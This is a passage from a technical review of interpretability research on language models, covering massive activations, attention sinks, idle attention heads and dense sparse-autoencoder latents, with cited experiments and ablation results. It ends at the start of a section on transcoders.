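Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would break. It tended to do more harm in models where the values rise sharply in the early layers, stay flat, and fall sharply at the end, but Gemma 7B broke without following that pattern. Size and family don't explain which models break. In Gemma 3, zeroing raised the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter model from 6.9 to 172, while the perplexity of the 1-billion and 12-billion models barely changed.

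One possible explanation is that later layers rebuild the values in some models. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values at a single layer, but in OPT and Phi-2 they build up gradually over many layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and blocking a single stage removed only part of their effect.

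Gemma 2 9B also fits this explanation. Leaving out its BOS token raises perplexity from 6.4 to 123, but zeroing the massive activations raises it only to 7.1. The model relies on something about that token, and zeroing the activations at one layer may not have removed it. Gemma 2 2B fits less well, because its values also grow through the layers but zeroing them did serious damage. A small effect in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't need the constant.

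### How an early layer produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the values to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones. In Llama and Qwen models, a feed-forward layer has three matrices:

output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) × W_up h),

where h is the token's vector after normalisation and × multiplies entry by entry. SiLU(x) is x ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which is close to x for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. Each neuron thus computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through SiLU and multiplies the results.

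In the neurons that produce massive activations in Llama 2 7B, both sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. Call this direction s, with length 1. If SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, the neuron is multiplying two nearly proportional numbers, which is close to squaring one of them. The output in a channel k with massive activations is then roughly

output in channel k ≈ λ_k × (s · h)²,

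where λ_k is a very large constant from the weights. Normalisation fixes the length of h, so only its direction matters, and (s · h)² is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between s and h. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an output 900 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.03.

All the affected channels share nearly the same s, so their values appear together and in nearly fixed proportions that depend only on the λ's.

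First tokens line up with s because they attend only to themselves. Each attention layer therefore multiplies every first token's vector by the same matrix, and training can shape that matrix to turn the vector towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through nearly the same process.

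The amplifier can consist of very few weights. Oh and colleagues fed a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to each model and ranked the neurons in the relevant feed-forward layer by their activation. They call the top neurons' weights in the gate and up projection matrices "massive weights". In Llama 3 8B, the top five neurons have 40,960 such weights, or 0.0005% of the model. Zeroing them lowered average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they were kept and all the other weights in the same two matrices were zeroed, accuracy was 71.0%.

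The experiment changed only one of the model's 32 layers, so it supports a narrower claim than Oh and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights. In that layer, producing the constant matters far more to accuracy than everything else the feed-forward network computes. Even this result varies between models. Keeping only the top five neurons' weights reduced Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%. Mixtral, which routes each token to a few experts, declined considerably only after the researchers zeroed the weights of the top 50 neurons in one expert. The router sent the BOS token to that expert with a much higher probability than to any other.

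### From a large value to an attention sink

Massive activations persist through the middle layers, which usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. But normalisation rescales the vector before any layer uses it.

The averages from Llama 2 7B illustrate this effect. A first token might have values of 2,557 in one channel, −1,507 in another and about 0.2 elsewhere, giving it a length of about 2,968. Normalisation multiplies each entry by √4,096 = 64 and divides it by that length. The two large values become 55 and −32.5, while a value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Entries in an ordinary token have a typical size of 1 after this step, so the next layer receives almost no information about the first token's word.

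As a result, the vectors of tokens with massive activations become almost identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between these vectors in Llama 2 7B, though they had differed before the amplifying layer. Qwen3 4B doesn't add a BOS token, so its first token can be any word. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's vector in this model still pointed in nearly the same direction across inputs from different tasks.

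Normalisation probably also explains why mean ablation was harmless. Across the 100 texts, the larger value in Llama 2 7B had a standard deviation of 141, hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, so it could in principle carry information. But both values had standard deviations of 5.5% of their averages (83 out of 1,507 for the smaller one). If they rise and fall together, as the shared direction s implies, their ratio stays the same and normalisation removes the variation.

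An attention head computes its keys from these normalised vectors, so a token with massive activations has nearly the same key in every text. It becomes a sink only in heads whose queries are mostly closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. As this predicts, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and attention concentrates on the same tokens from layer 3. Those tokens also add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every later token, so this vector acts as a second constant.

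*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports causal evidence from Llama 3 8B. Removing the feed-forward contribution that creates the massive activations at the BOS token left no attention sinks in any layer. This model's sinks therefore depend on massive activations, but models trained with a different normalisation step can have sinks without them.

Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward sublayer of layer 31 (out of 32) does this. If the massive activations stayed, the final normalisation would make all the tokens that have them look alike, and the model would predict nearly the same next token after each. The information about the word is still in the residual stream at that point, and cancelling the large values makes it readable again.

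Even among massive activations, size is a poor guide to effect. Normalisation keeps only proportions, so an activation that already dominates its vector has little further effect if it grows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models under different settings and recorded the largest activation in each. Removing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 34% and perplexity was slightly worse (10.4 against 10.1). Training on twice as much text roughly halved the largest activation, while the share of heads with sinks rose to 63%.

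The largest activations can be too big for the number format that stores them. Owen and colleagues note that activations in Gemma 3 can exceed 65,536, the approximate limit of a common 16-bit format, and become infinite.

### A single channel that can switch them off

The quadratic formula relies on SiLU leaving its input nearly unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked this in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23.

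One proposal is that a single channel of the input to the feed-forward layer controls whether massive activations appear. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is channel 894 of 2,048. In one example, the first token's value in that channel was 8.8, while its values in all other channels were below 2 in magnitude. Later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Each of the other five models has such a channel at a different position, and in three of them its value must be strongly negative for massive activations to appear.

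Mao and colleagues prove that the output is still quadratic in this case. Let x be the value in the gating channel and hold the other channels fixed. As x grows, each neuron's gate input becomes either very positive, where SiLU returns it almost unchanged, or very negative, where SiLU returns almost zero. The neurons with open gates each contribute something proportional to x², so

output ≈ x² × (a fixed vector that depends only on the weights).

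In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron out of 8,192 supplies nearly all of that fixed vector, and its output weights are concentrated in a few channels of the residual stream. The theorem describes the limit of very large x, and 8.8 is not very large, so applying the theorem at that value needs experimental support.

The researchers gave the feed-forward layer random vectors with a few large entries. When they moved the largest entry into channel 894, the output had massive activations, with a maximum of about 400. When they moved it into channel 0 or 1742, the output had none. This is good evidence that a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce massive activations, even in a meaningless input.

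Whether it is necessary is less clear. In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token in ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The token normally received 89% on average, and it still received about that much when they set the channel to any value above −2.5. Its share fell to about 46% only when the value was below −7.5, where the massive activations also disappeared.

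Because that range includes zero, a researcher who tested the channel by zero ablation would have seen no effect on the sink and might have concluded that the channel was irrelevant. The sink also doesn't need a large positive value in this channel, so other channels must help to sustain it. Some of the remaining 46% is unavoidable, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would still give the first token 29% on average.

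Mao and colleagues don't explain why training turns one particular channel into the gating channel. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) examines why one channel rather than another comes to carry the massive activations, a related question that earlier work had left open. It describes a random start during training, followed by growth and competition.

### Other effects of the constant

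A constant vector that the model needs may still be stronger than is ideal. Shi and colleagues argue that its rigidity makes attention adapt less to the text. They weakened it in a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B by zeroing some of the attention input channels that normalisation amplifies most. This weakened the sinks without removing them. Accuracy rose on all five tests without further training, but only by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

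Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different benefit, which is that massive activations make a network's output more stable under small changes to its input. Their argument is easiest to follow for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero when its weighted input w · x + b is negative. The neuron switches on at the boundary where this sum is zero, and the distance from an input x to the boundary is

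|w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖.

If one entry of x is very large and the neuron's weight on it isn't too small, the sum is far from zero, so a small change to the input can't switch the neuron on or off. When this holds for most neurons, the network responds linearly to small changes.

To test this, the researchers zeroed the largest activations and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack, a small change to the input chosen to alter the output. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four activations cut this share from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones cut it to 57%. But the model's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 63% to 26%, so the instability may result from general damage to the model. The result for a small vision transformer is more convincing because the model's accuracy fell by only about a sixth, from 72% to 59%, while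 the share of stable predictions fell by almost half, from 40% to 22%.

Fahradyan and colleagues also report massive activations in ResNet18, an image network built from convolutions, and in a plain feed-forward network with residual connections. Neither has attention heads, so attention sinks can't be the only reason networks develop such large values.

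## How can one tell that an attention head is doing nothing?

An attention head counts as doing nothing on an input if its output is so small that setting it to zero barely changes the model's predictions. To test this, one can measure the size of the output and then remove the head on the same input. Much earlier work instead counted a head as idle if it sent most of its attention to a sink, which finds some idle heads but misses many others.

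### How a head can run and add almost nothing

A head performs a no-op when most of its weight goes to tokens with short values. What it still adds has an upper limit, because the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths:

length of output ≤ sum over all tokens of (weight on token × length of its value).

Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the BOS token, whose value has length 0.02, and the other 5% on tokens whose values have length 1. The output's length is then at most

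0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069.

If the BOS token's value also had length 1, the limit on the output's length would be 1 instead of 0.069. Most of the 0.069 comes from the 5% of weight on ordinary tokens, and the output is shorter than this limit if their values point in different directions and partly cancel. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same inequality to explain no-ops.

Real heads come fairly close to this example. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head takes from the BOS token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head put 95% of its attention on BOS, its output would be at most about a tenth as long as an ordinary token's vector.

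Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn the inequality around. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, the output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) ÷ (1 − ε).

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.125. So a head with a strong sink can produce a tiny output only if the sink's value is short, which a high attention weight doesn't establish by itself. A head can also produce a tiny output without a strong sink on the first token if it splits its attention between several tokens with short values, or if all its values are short.

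### Early evidence from BERT

The idea of a no-op in attention goes back at least to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the separator tokens that end each passage, compared with about 1/64 if attention were even. The separators sent over 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other, so they probably weren't collecting a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed that heads attend to separators as a no-op when their function doesn't apply. In support, they found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's training loss.

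Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the weight is only half of what a token contributes. Their norm-based analysis ("norm" means length) measures

contribution of a token = weight on the token × length of its transformed value,

where the transformed value is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it put all its weight on that token. By this measure, BERT's separators contributed little. The two factors offset each other, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

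The same analysis showed that common words have shorter transformed values. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and this length was 0.75, while its correlation with the attention weight was only 0.06. Frequent words therefore have less influence in BERT than their attention weights suggest. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words with their translations more accurately using both the weights and these lengths than using the weights alone.

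### Sinks that add a constant

Some sinks have value vectors of normal length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. In the early and middle layers of the largest model, many sinks had values less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. In deeper layers, another group had values of normal length.

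The researchers then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final description of each image patch. Setting the short values to zero made little difference, but replacing them with an ordinary token's value did much more damage. Removing attention to these sinks was also disruptive, presumably because the attention then went to other tokens. Setting the broadcast sinks' values to zero changed the descriptions substantially, but replacing them with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, had a much smaller effect.

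The model depends on what a broadcast head adds, so the head is not idle. But most of what it adds is a constant that carries little information about the particular image. These experiments covered only vision models, though sink tokens in Llama 2 7B also add a constant vector to the attention output, which looks like the same effect.

### Heads that switch on and off

A head can be idle on some tokens and active on others. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) identifies a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. In one example, apostrophes scored about 7 and the BOS token about 2, so after softmax an apostrophe gets about exp(5) ≈ 148 times as much attention as BOS. Barbero and colleagues found that the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe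 the longest, so the head makes a large change just after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. Because they didn't ablate the head, this evidence shows when its output is small but not how much the model needs it.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) ablated head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B. This head sends most of its attention to the first token on Wikipedia text but spreads it over other tokens on code from GitHub. When they set the head's values to zero, the model's prediction loss rose considerably on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. They chose this head because the condition under which it is active was easy to interpret. Many other heads also depended on context, but often in less obvious ways.

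They also built a small task that completely separated the two states. Most characters in its text follow the letter statistics of Shakespeare, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeats the character before that trigger. In a trained one-layer model, the single attention head attended to the previous character at these triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else. Zeroing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but left the others unaffected. Zeroing the feed-forward layer made the other predictions almost random, while copying remained much better than chance.

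The necessity proof uses a synthetic task that Ran-Milo modelled on the apostrophe head and the Llama head. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves a similar result, under a mild geometric assumption, for heads that either copy an earlier token or output zero.

Guo and colleagues attribute the attention sink's short value vector to a feedback loop during training. When the BOS token's value vector adds little, shifting attention to BOS removes unwanted contributions from other tokens, so training raises BOS's attention score. Once BOS receives most of the attention, anything its value vector adds affects many predictions, so training pushes that vector towards one that changes none of them.

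In a simplified version of the model, the score provably grows like ½ log t, where t is training time. Softmax takes the exponential of the score, and this exponential grows like √t, so the weight left for other tokens eventually halves each time training time quadruples. The proof holds the value fixed while the score changes, and a companion result holds the score fixed while the value changes. When both can change, the model also has perfect solutions with weak sinks, so the theory doesn't fully explain why sinks become so strong. But training records from OLMo 7B, an open language model, fit the feedback account. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to between 90% and 100%, and their values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

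Some induction heads, a well-studied type, also idle on ordinary text. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated passage. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that three of these heads in the smallest GPT-2 sent 79% to 97% of their attention to the BOS token on ordinary text. Li then gave the model a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy. The heads still attended to BOS during the original string, but during the copy they sent 84% to 93% of their attention to the positions that induction requires.

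Li found related changes in Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B by measuring how much a head's attention pattern can amplify differences between tokens. This measure rose more, relative to shuffled patterns, in heads with stronger induction behaviour. The correlation was 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia, but only 0.18 in Llama.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* finds individual neurons that help turn attention heads off. Some neurons in GPT-2 medium write a vector that makes a later head's query more similar to the BOS token's key. The paper tests one such neuron in layer 4 by deleting its contribution from the input of a single head in layer 5, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Where the neuron had been strongly active, the head then paid less attention to BOS and the norm of its output increased, so the neuron had been suppressing the head's output.

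### Twelve ways to score an idle head

The case studies above examine a few heads at a time. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested which measurements find idle heads across whole models. They compared six basic scores:

| What the score measures | When a head counts as idle |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | It is high |
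| Average entropy (spread) of the attention weights | It is low, so attention goes to few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value | It is short |
| Average length of all values | It is short |
| Length of the output at the last token | It is short |
| Average length of the output over all tokens | It is short |

They used each score both unchanged and divided by the average for the head's layer, giving 12 scores in total. The division matters because typical lengths differ greatly between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

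The scores flag quite different heads. When each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the basic first-token score flagged fewer than 19% of the heads chosen by any one of the ten scores not based on first-token attention. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 10%.

To find out which selections were right, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each input, they scored every head and zeroed the outputs of the flagged heads, so the removed heads could differ between questions. They varied the threshold and recorded the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The table shows some of the results.

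| Model | Removable heads, first-token attention | Removable heads, best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.34% | 8.05% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

On average, more than 12% of heads were removable. Testing only for attention to the first token missed removable heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads. The best single score was the average length of a head's output relative to the layer. It found the most removable heads in 8 of the 14 models and ranked in the top three in 13 for accuracy over the whole range of thresholds.

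The comparison somewhat favours the newer scores, because the right-hand column uses the best of eleven scores for each model. The gap is especially large for the four versions of OLMo 2 7B among the 14 models. Without them, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%, which narrows the gap to 4.4 percentage points.

First-token attention is a poor way to identify idle heads in OLMo 2 models, partly because these models also use later tokens as sinks. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token. A head that sends all its attention to a later sink can be completely idle but have a low first-token score.

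Longer texts cause another problem because they give a head more tokens to attend to. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU, where prompts run to about 3,000 tokens, the researchers had to count any head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention, which is too small a share to call the token a sink. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with much shorter prompts, the threshold was 26.5%. The threshold for a head's relative output length stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 on these two benchmarks and a third, WinoGrande.

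Output length isn't a perfect test either. A short vector can still matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction, so the researchers also checked accuracy after removing the heads. They checked it only on multiple-choice questions that a model answers in a single pass. When a model writes a long text, one wrongly removed head could change a token and affect everything after it. The method also doesn't save much computation, since it has to compute a head's output before measuring its length.

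### Idle on one input, needed on another

The 12% of heads that can be removed may differ from one input to the next. Imagine a model with 1,000 heads, each idle on a different 12% of inputs. About 120 heads could be removed on a typical input, yet every head would be needed on most inputs. Real heads are less evenly divided, but the removable share did vary with the task. With the best score for each model, it averaged 12% on MMLU, 14% on WinoGrande and 21% on PIQA. Removing heads separately for each input is a different experiment from permanently deleting heads that often attend to a sink.

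"Idle" therefore describes a head on a particular input, and sometimes only at a particular token. Someone who measured the Llama 2 head only on Wikipedia would conclude that the model didn't need it, but removing it would make the model worse at handling code. A larger sample of Wikipedia articles wouldn't correct the mistake, because it would still contain little code.

A head that spends most of its attention on a sink can still affect the rest of the model when the condition it responds to occurs. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined induction heads that sent more than 60% of their attention to the BOS token on average. The study switched these heads off by forcing them to attend only to BOS, which imitates their normal idle state and preserves any constant contribution from the BOS token. Switching off one head significantly lowered the average activation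 of a neuron that helps regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Switching off either of two other heads had little effect alone, but lowered the activation further when the first was also off.

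## Are sparse-autoencoder latents that fire on many tokens noise or signal?

Training pushes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild each activation from a few latents, so most latents fire rarely. But many SAEs also contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. The texts they fire on seldom suggest an obvious meaning. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, Brian Chen and Josh Batson write that they and their colleagues had often assumed such latents were noise.

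Later evidence suggests that dense latents reflect real structure in a model's activations and some have a clear function. But researchers have explained fewer than half of them, and some may combine several rarer signals.

### Why training for sparsity permits dense latents

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on a token. A typical JumpReLU SAE pays a fixed penalty, λ, for each active latent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that, averaged over many tokens, this comes to

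average penalty = λ × (sum of all the latents' activation frequencies).

The sparsity penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' firing rates, so ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens incur a penalty of 0.5λ, the same as nine latents at 1% and one at 41%. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it fixes the same sum at k.

A dense latent can therefore remain after training if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty. Such latents most likely represent directions along which the residual stream varies a lot on most tokens. That variation may be meaningful, but the training objective doesn't require it to be.

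### The densest latents in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues trained several SAEs in different ways on layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 and found that the same dense latents recurred across them. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens and activated more strongly towards the end of the text. The next, at about 35%, was stronger near the beginning, except at the first token. A third, at about 30%, had its largest values at the first token, where GPT-2 also has its massive activations. Another, at about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves.

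This recurrence suggests that the latents weren't accidents of a particular training run. But much of their activity looked like noise. The texts in this study were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up 1.6% of all tokens. About 95% of the third latent's firings must therefore have been on other tokens. Those firings were mostly much weaker than the typical first-token value of 14.6 to 14.8, and they followed no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues conjecture that they are interference, meaning that other tokens' vectors happen to point slightly in the first-token direction. If so, this latent carries a rare, clear signal plus a lot of faint noise, and it wouldn't be dense if the threshold for counting it as active were higher.

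### Retraining without the dense directions

To test whether SAE training creates dense latents by itself, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span (all linear combinations of their directions). They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

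The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number stayed stable after roughly the first 100,000 steps.

The dense latents come from something in the model's activations, because if training produced them from any activations, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. But this doesn't show that the source is meaningful. Deleting a direction full of meaningless variation, or a region where many rare signals overlap, would have the same effect on the new SAE.

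An earlier workshop version of the study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. Just as many pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface, many sets of latents can describe the same subspace, and each SAE seems to learn a different set. A single dense latent may therefore mix two signals that would each be easy to understand separately, which would help explain why so many dense latents look uninterpretable one at a time.

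### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs whose directions are nearly opposite. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues give each latent i an antipodality score:

score of i = the largest value, over all other latents j, of (cosine similarity of the encoders of i and j) × (cosine similarity of their decoders).

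If both similarities are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also scored highly in the other SAEs they tested, which covered GPT-2 and Gemma, and the TopK and JumpReLU designs.

A pair of latents pointing in opposite directions encodes a position on a line. Suppose the residual stream ranges from −3 to +3 along some direction. A latent can't be negative, so one latent can only represent the values above zero, and the SAE needs the second for the values below.

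Gao and colleagues had also noticed opposite latents in GPT-2, but they suspected an optimisation failure in which the less dense latent cancels spurious activity in its partner. That would require both latents to fire on the same token. The workshop study found that paired latents never do, which favours the explanation based on a line, at least for the latents it examined.

The pairs also change what activation frequency measures. Some quantities, such as the distance from the start of a text, have a value on every token. If one latent represents the high values and its partner the low ones, each could fire on nearly half of all tokens. Their frequencies would then depend mainly on where the SAE places zero, and would be a poor measure of how often the model uses the quantity.

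### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. Each class has an automatic test with a cutoff they chose for illustration.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The value along the latent's direction rises or falls with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence (rank correlation above 0.4 in magnitude) | Latent 4341 in layer 5 is active at the beginnings of sentences |
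| Context-binding | When steering a pair of latents changes the topic of the model's continuation, over 75% of the changes are in the intended direction | Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least | Latent 14325 in layer 25 affects how uncertain the predictions are |
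| Alphabet | Of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes most (or suppresses most), at least 90 start with the same character | Latent 15287 in layer 25 affects tokens that start with R |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent fires (AUC above 0.75) | Latent 15089 in layer 2 fires on words that carry much of the meaning |
| Principal-component | The latent's direction is close to the one along which activations vary most (cosine similarity above 0.75) | One opposite pair rebuilds most of this direction, and its meaning is unknown |

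AUC measures how well one thing predicts another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. For many dense latents in the early layers, the meaningful-word AUC was around 0.8, so the "meaningful-word" label fits them only roughly. Latent 15089 has an opposite partner that fires on function words such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which the researchers define as meaningful words.

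The position latents also overlap. Full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, so a latent that tracks the start of the sentence usually correlates with the start of the paragraph. Position is useful to represent on every token because the distance from the start of a sentence always helps predict whether a full stop comes next.

A high firing frequency may be weak evidence of a latent's function, as alphabet latents show. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens. Another latent in the same layer promotes tokens that start with "br" and fires on only 0.6%. Both seem to have the same function, making the next token more or less likely to start with certain letters, but the R latent covers more of the vocabulary.

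The classes appear at different depths. Sentence and paragraph latents are common before layer 10, context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and dense alphabet latents only at the end. The number of dense latents stays steady through most of the model and rises in the last two layers, just before the model converts its final vector into a prediction.

### Steering the context-binding latents

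Correlations like those in the table can't show whether the model uses a latent, so Sun and colleagues ran causal tests on two of the classes. To test pairs of context-binding latents, they gave Gemma 2 2B passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which either latent in a pair had fired. The model then continued each passage three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer it, they removed the pair's shared direction from the residual stream and added one latent's direction back at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the passage.

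Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the phrases of one latent or the other, or was unclear. Among the cases where steering changed the judgement, the researchers calculated the share that changed in the intended direction. This share would be about half if steering had no consistent effect. For one pair in layer 13, it was 81.5%. This pair had separated children's mental health from mentions of a podcast in one passage, and a restaurant chain's promotions from financial figures in another.

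So the same direction seems to represent different topics in different texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that it acts as a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is active. To test this, they repeated the judging with phrases on which the latents had fired in other texts. For the casino pair, the share of "unclear" judgements rose from 4.3% to 71.1%, and it rose similarly for the ten other pairs they list.

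The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation about a casino will resemble phrases from the same article more than phrases from unrelated articles, whatever the latent does. The researchers also acknowledge that the latents could represent a general property that is hard to describe. The steering result is stronger evidence because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes about.

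### How a nullspace latent changes uncertainty

At the end of the network, the model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix maps some directions almost to zero, and together these make up its approximate nullspace. A component that writes to these directions has little direct effect on the scores, yet much of the residual stream's length lies in them.

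A component that writes only to the nullspace of the matrix that produces the scores can still affect them indirectly, through the normalisation step just before the matrix. Suppose the part of the vector that the matrix responds to has length 3. If the component adds a vector of length 4 in the nullspace, at right angles to that part, the total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation divides by that length, so the part the matrix responds to shrinks to 60% of its previous size, and so do the differences between scores. If the scores of two candidate tokens differed by 2, they now differ by 1.2, and the probability of the higher-scoring token falls from 88% to 77%. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rises from 0.53 to 0.78 bits.

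To test whether nullspace latents work this way, Sun and colleagues replaced the residual stream's value along each latent's direction with a fixed value taken from the SAE's offset vector. They did the same for 50 randomly selected latents and compared the effects on entropy. Several nullspace latents had much larger effects than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Fixing the value along its direction lowered the entropy.

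They then repeated the ablation with normalisation frozen, so that it divided by the same number as in the intact model. The change in entropy was much smaller. The latent's direction therefore affects uncertainty mainly by changing the length of the vector, as in the example above. Earlier work had found the same mechanism in confidence-regulating neurons. The combined activity of latent 14325 and its opposite partner correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions.

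Not all nullspace latents have this function. Some had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these may track something else, such as the attention sink. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents in layer 25, but they are defined by their direction, and only some of them have a known effect.

### Bookkeeping or content?

Two kinds of dense latent are mostly bookkeeping: position latents, and the nullspace latents that regulate entropy without favouring any particular word.

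Context-binding latents carry content, since steering them changes the topic of the continuation. But what a given latent stands for depends on the text, so it can't be given a fixed label. Meaningful-word latents also carry content, though only a rough grammatical category. Alphabet latents describe the spelling of the next token instead of the meaning of the current one. They carry content in that they favour some words over others, and they aren't noise if the model uses them as their decoder vectors suggest, but Sun and colleagues didn't ablate them to check.

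The principal-component pair remains unclassified. It accounts for much of the variation in the activations, so including it helps an SAE reconstruct them, but its activity has no obvious interpretation. Sun and colleagues also found very frequent latents whose decoder vectors align with the SAE's own offset vector. These latents may help to reconstruct a nearly constant part of the activations, in which case they would serve reconstruction rather than represent a concept, but the alignment alone doesn't prove this.

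Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents the researchers found. Their title, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, is therefore broader than their evidence, and they say they don't claim all dense latents are meaningful.

### Dense features in a transcoder

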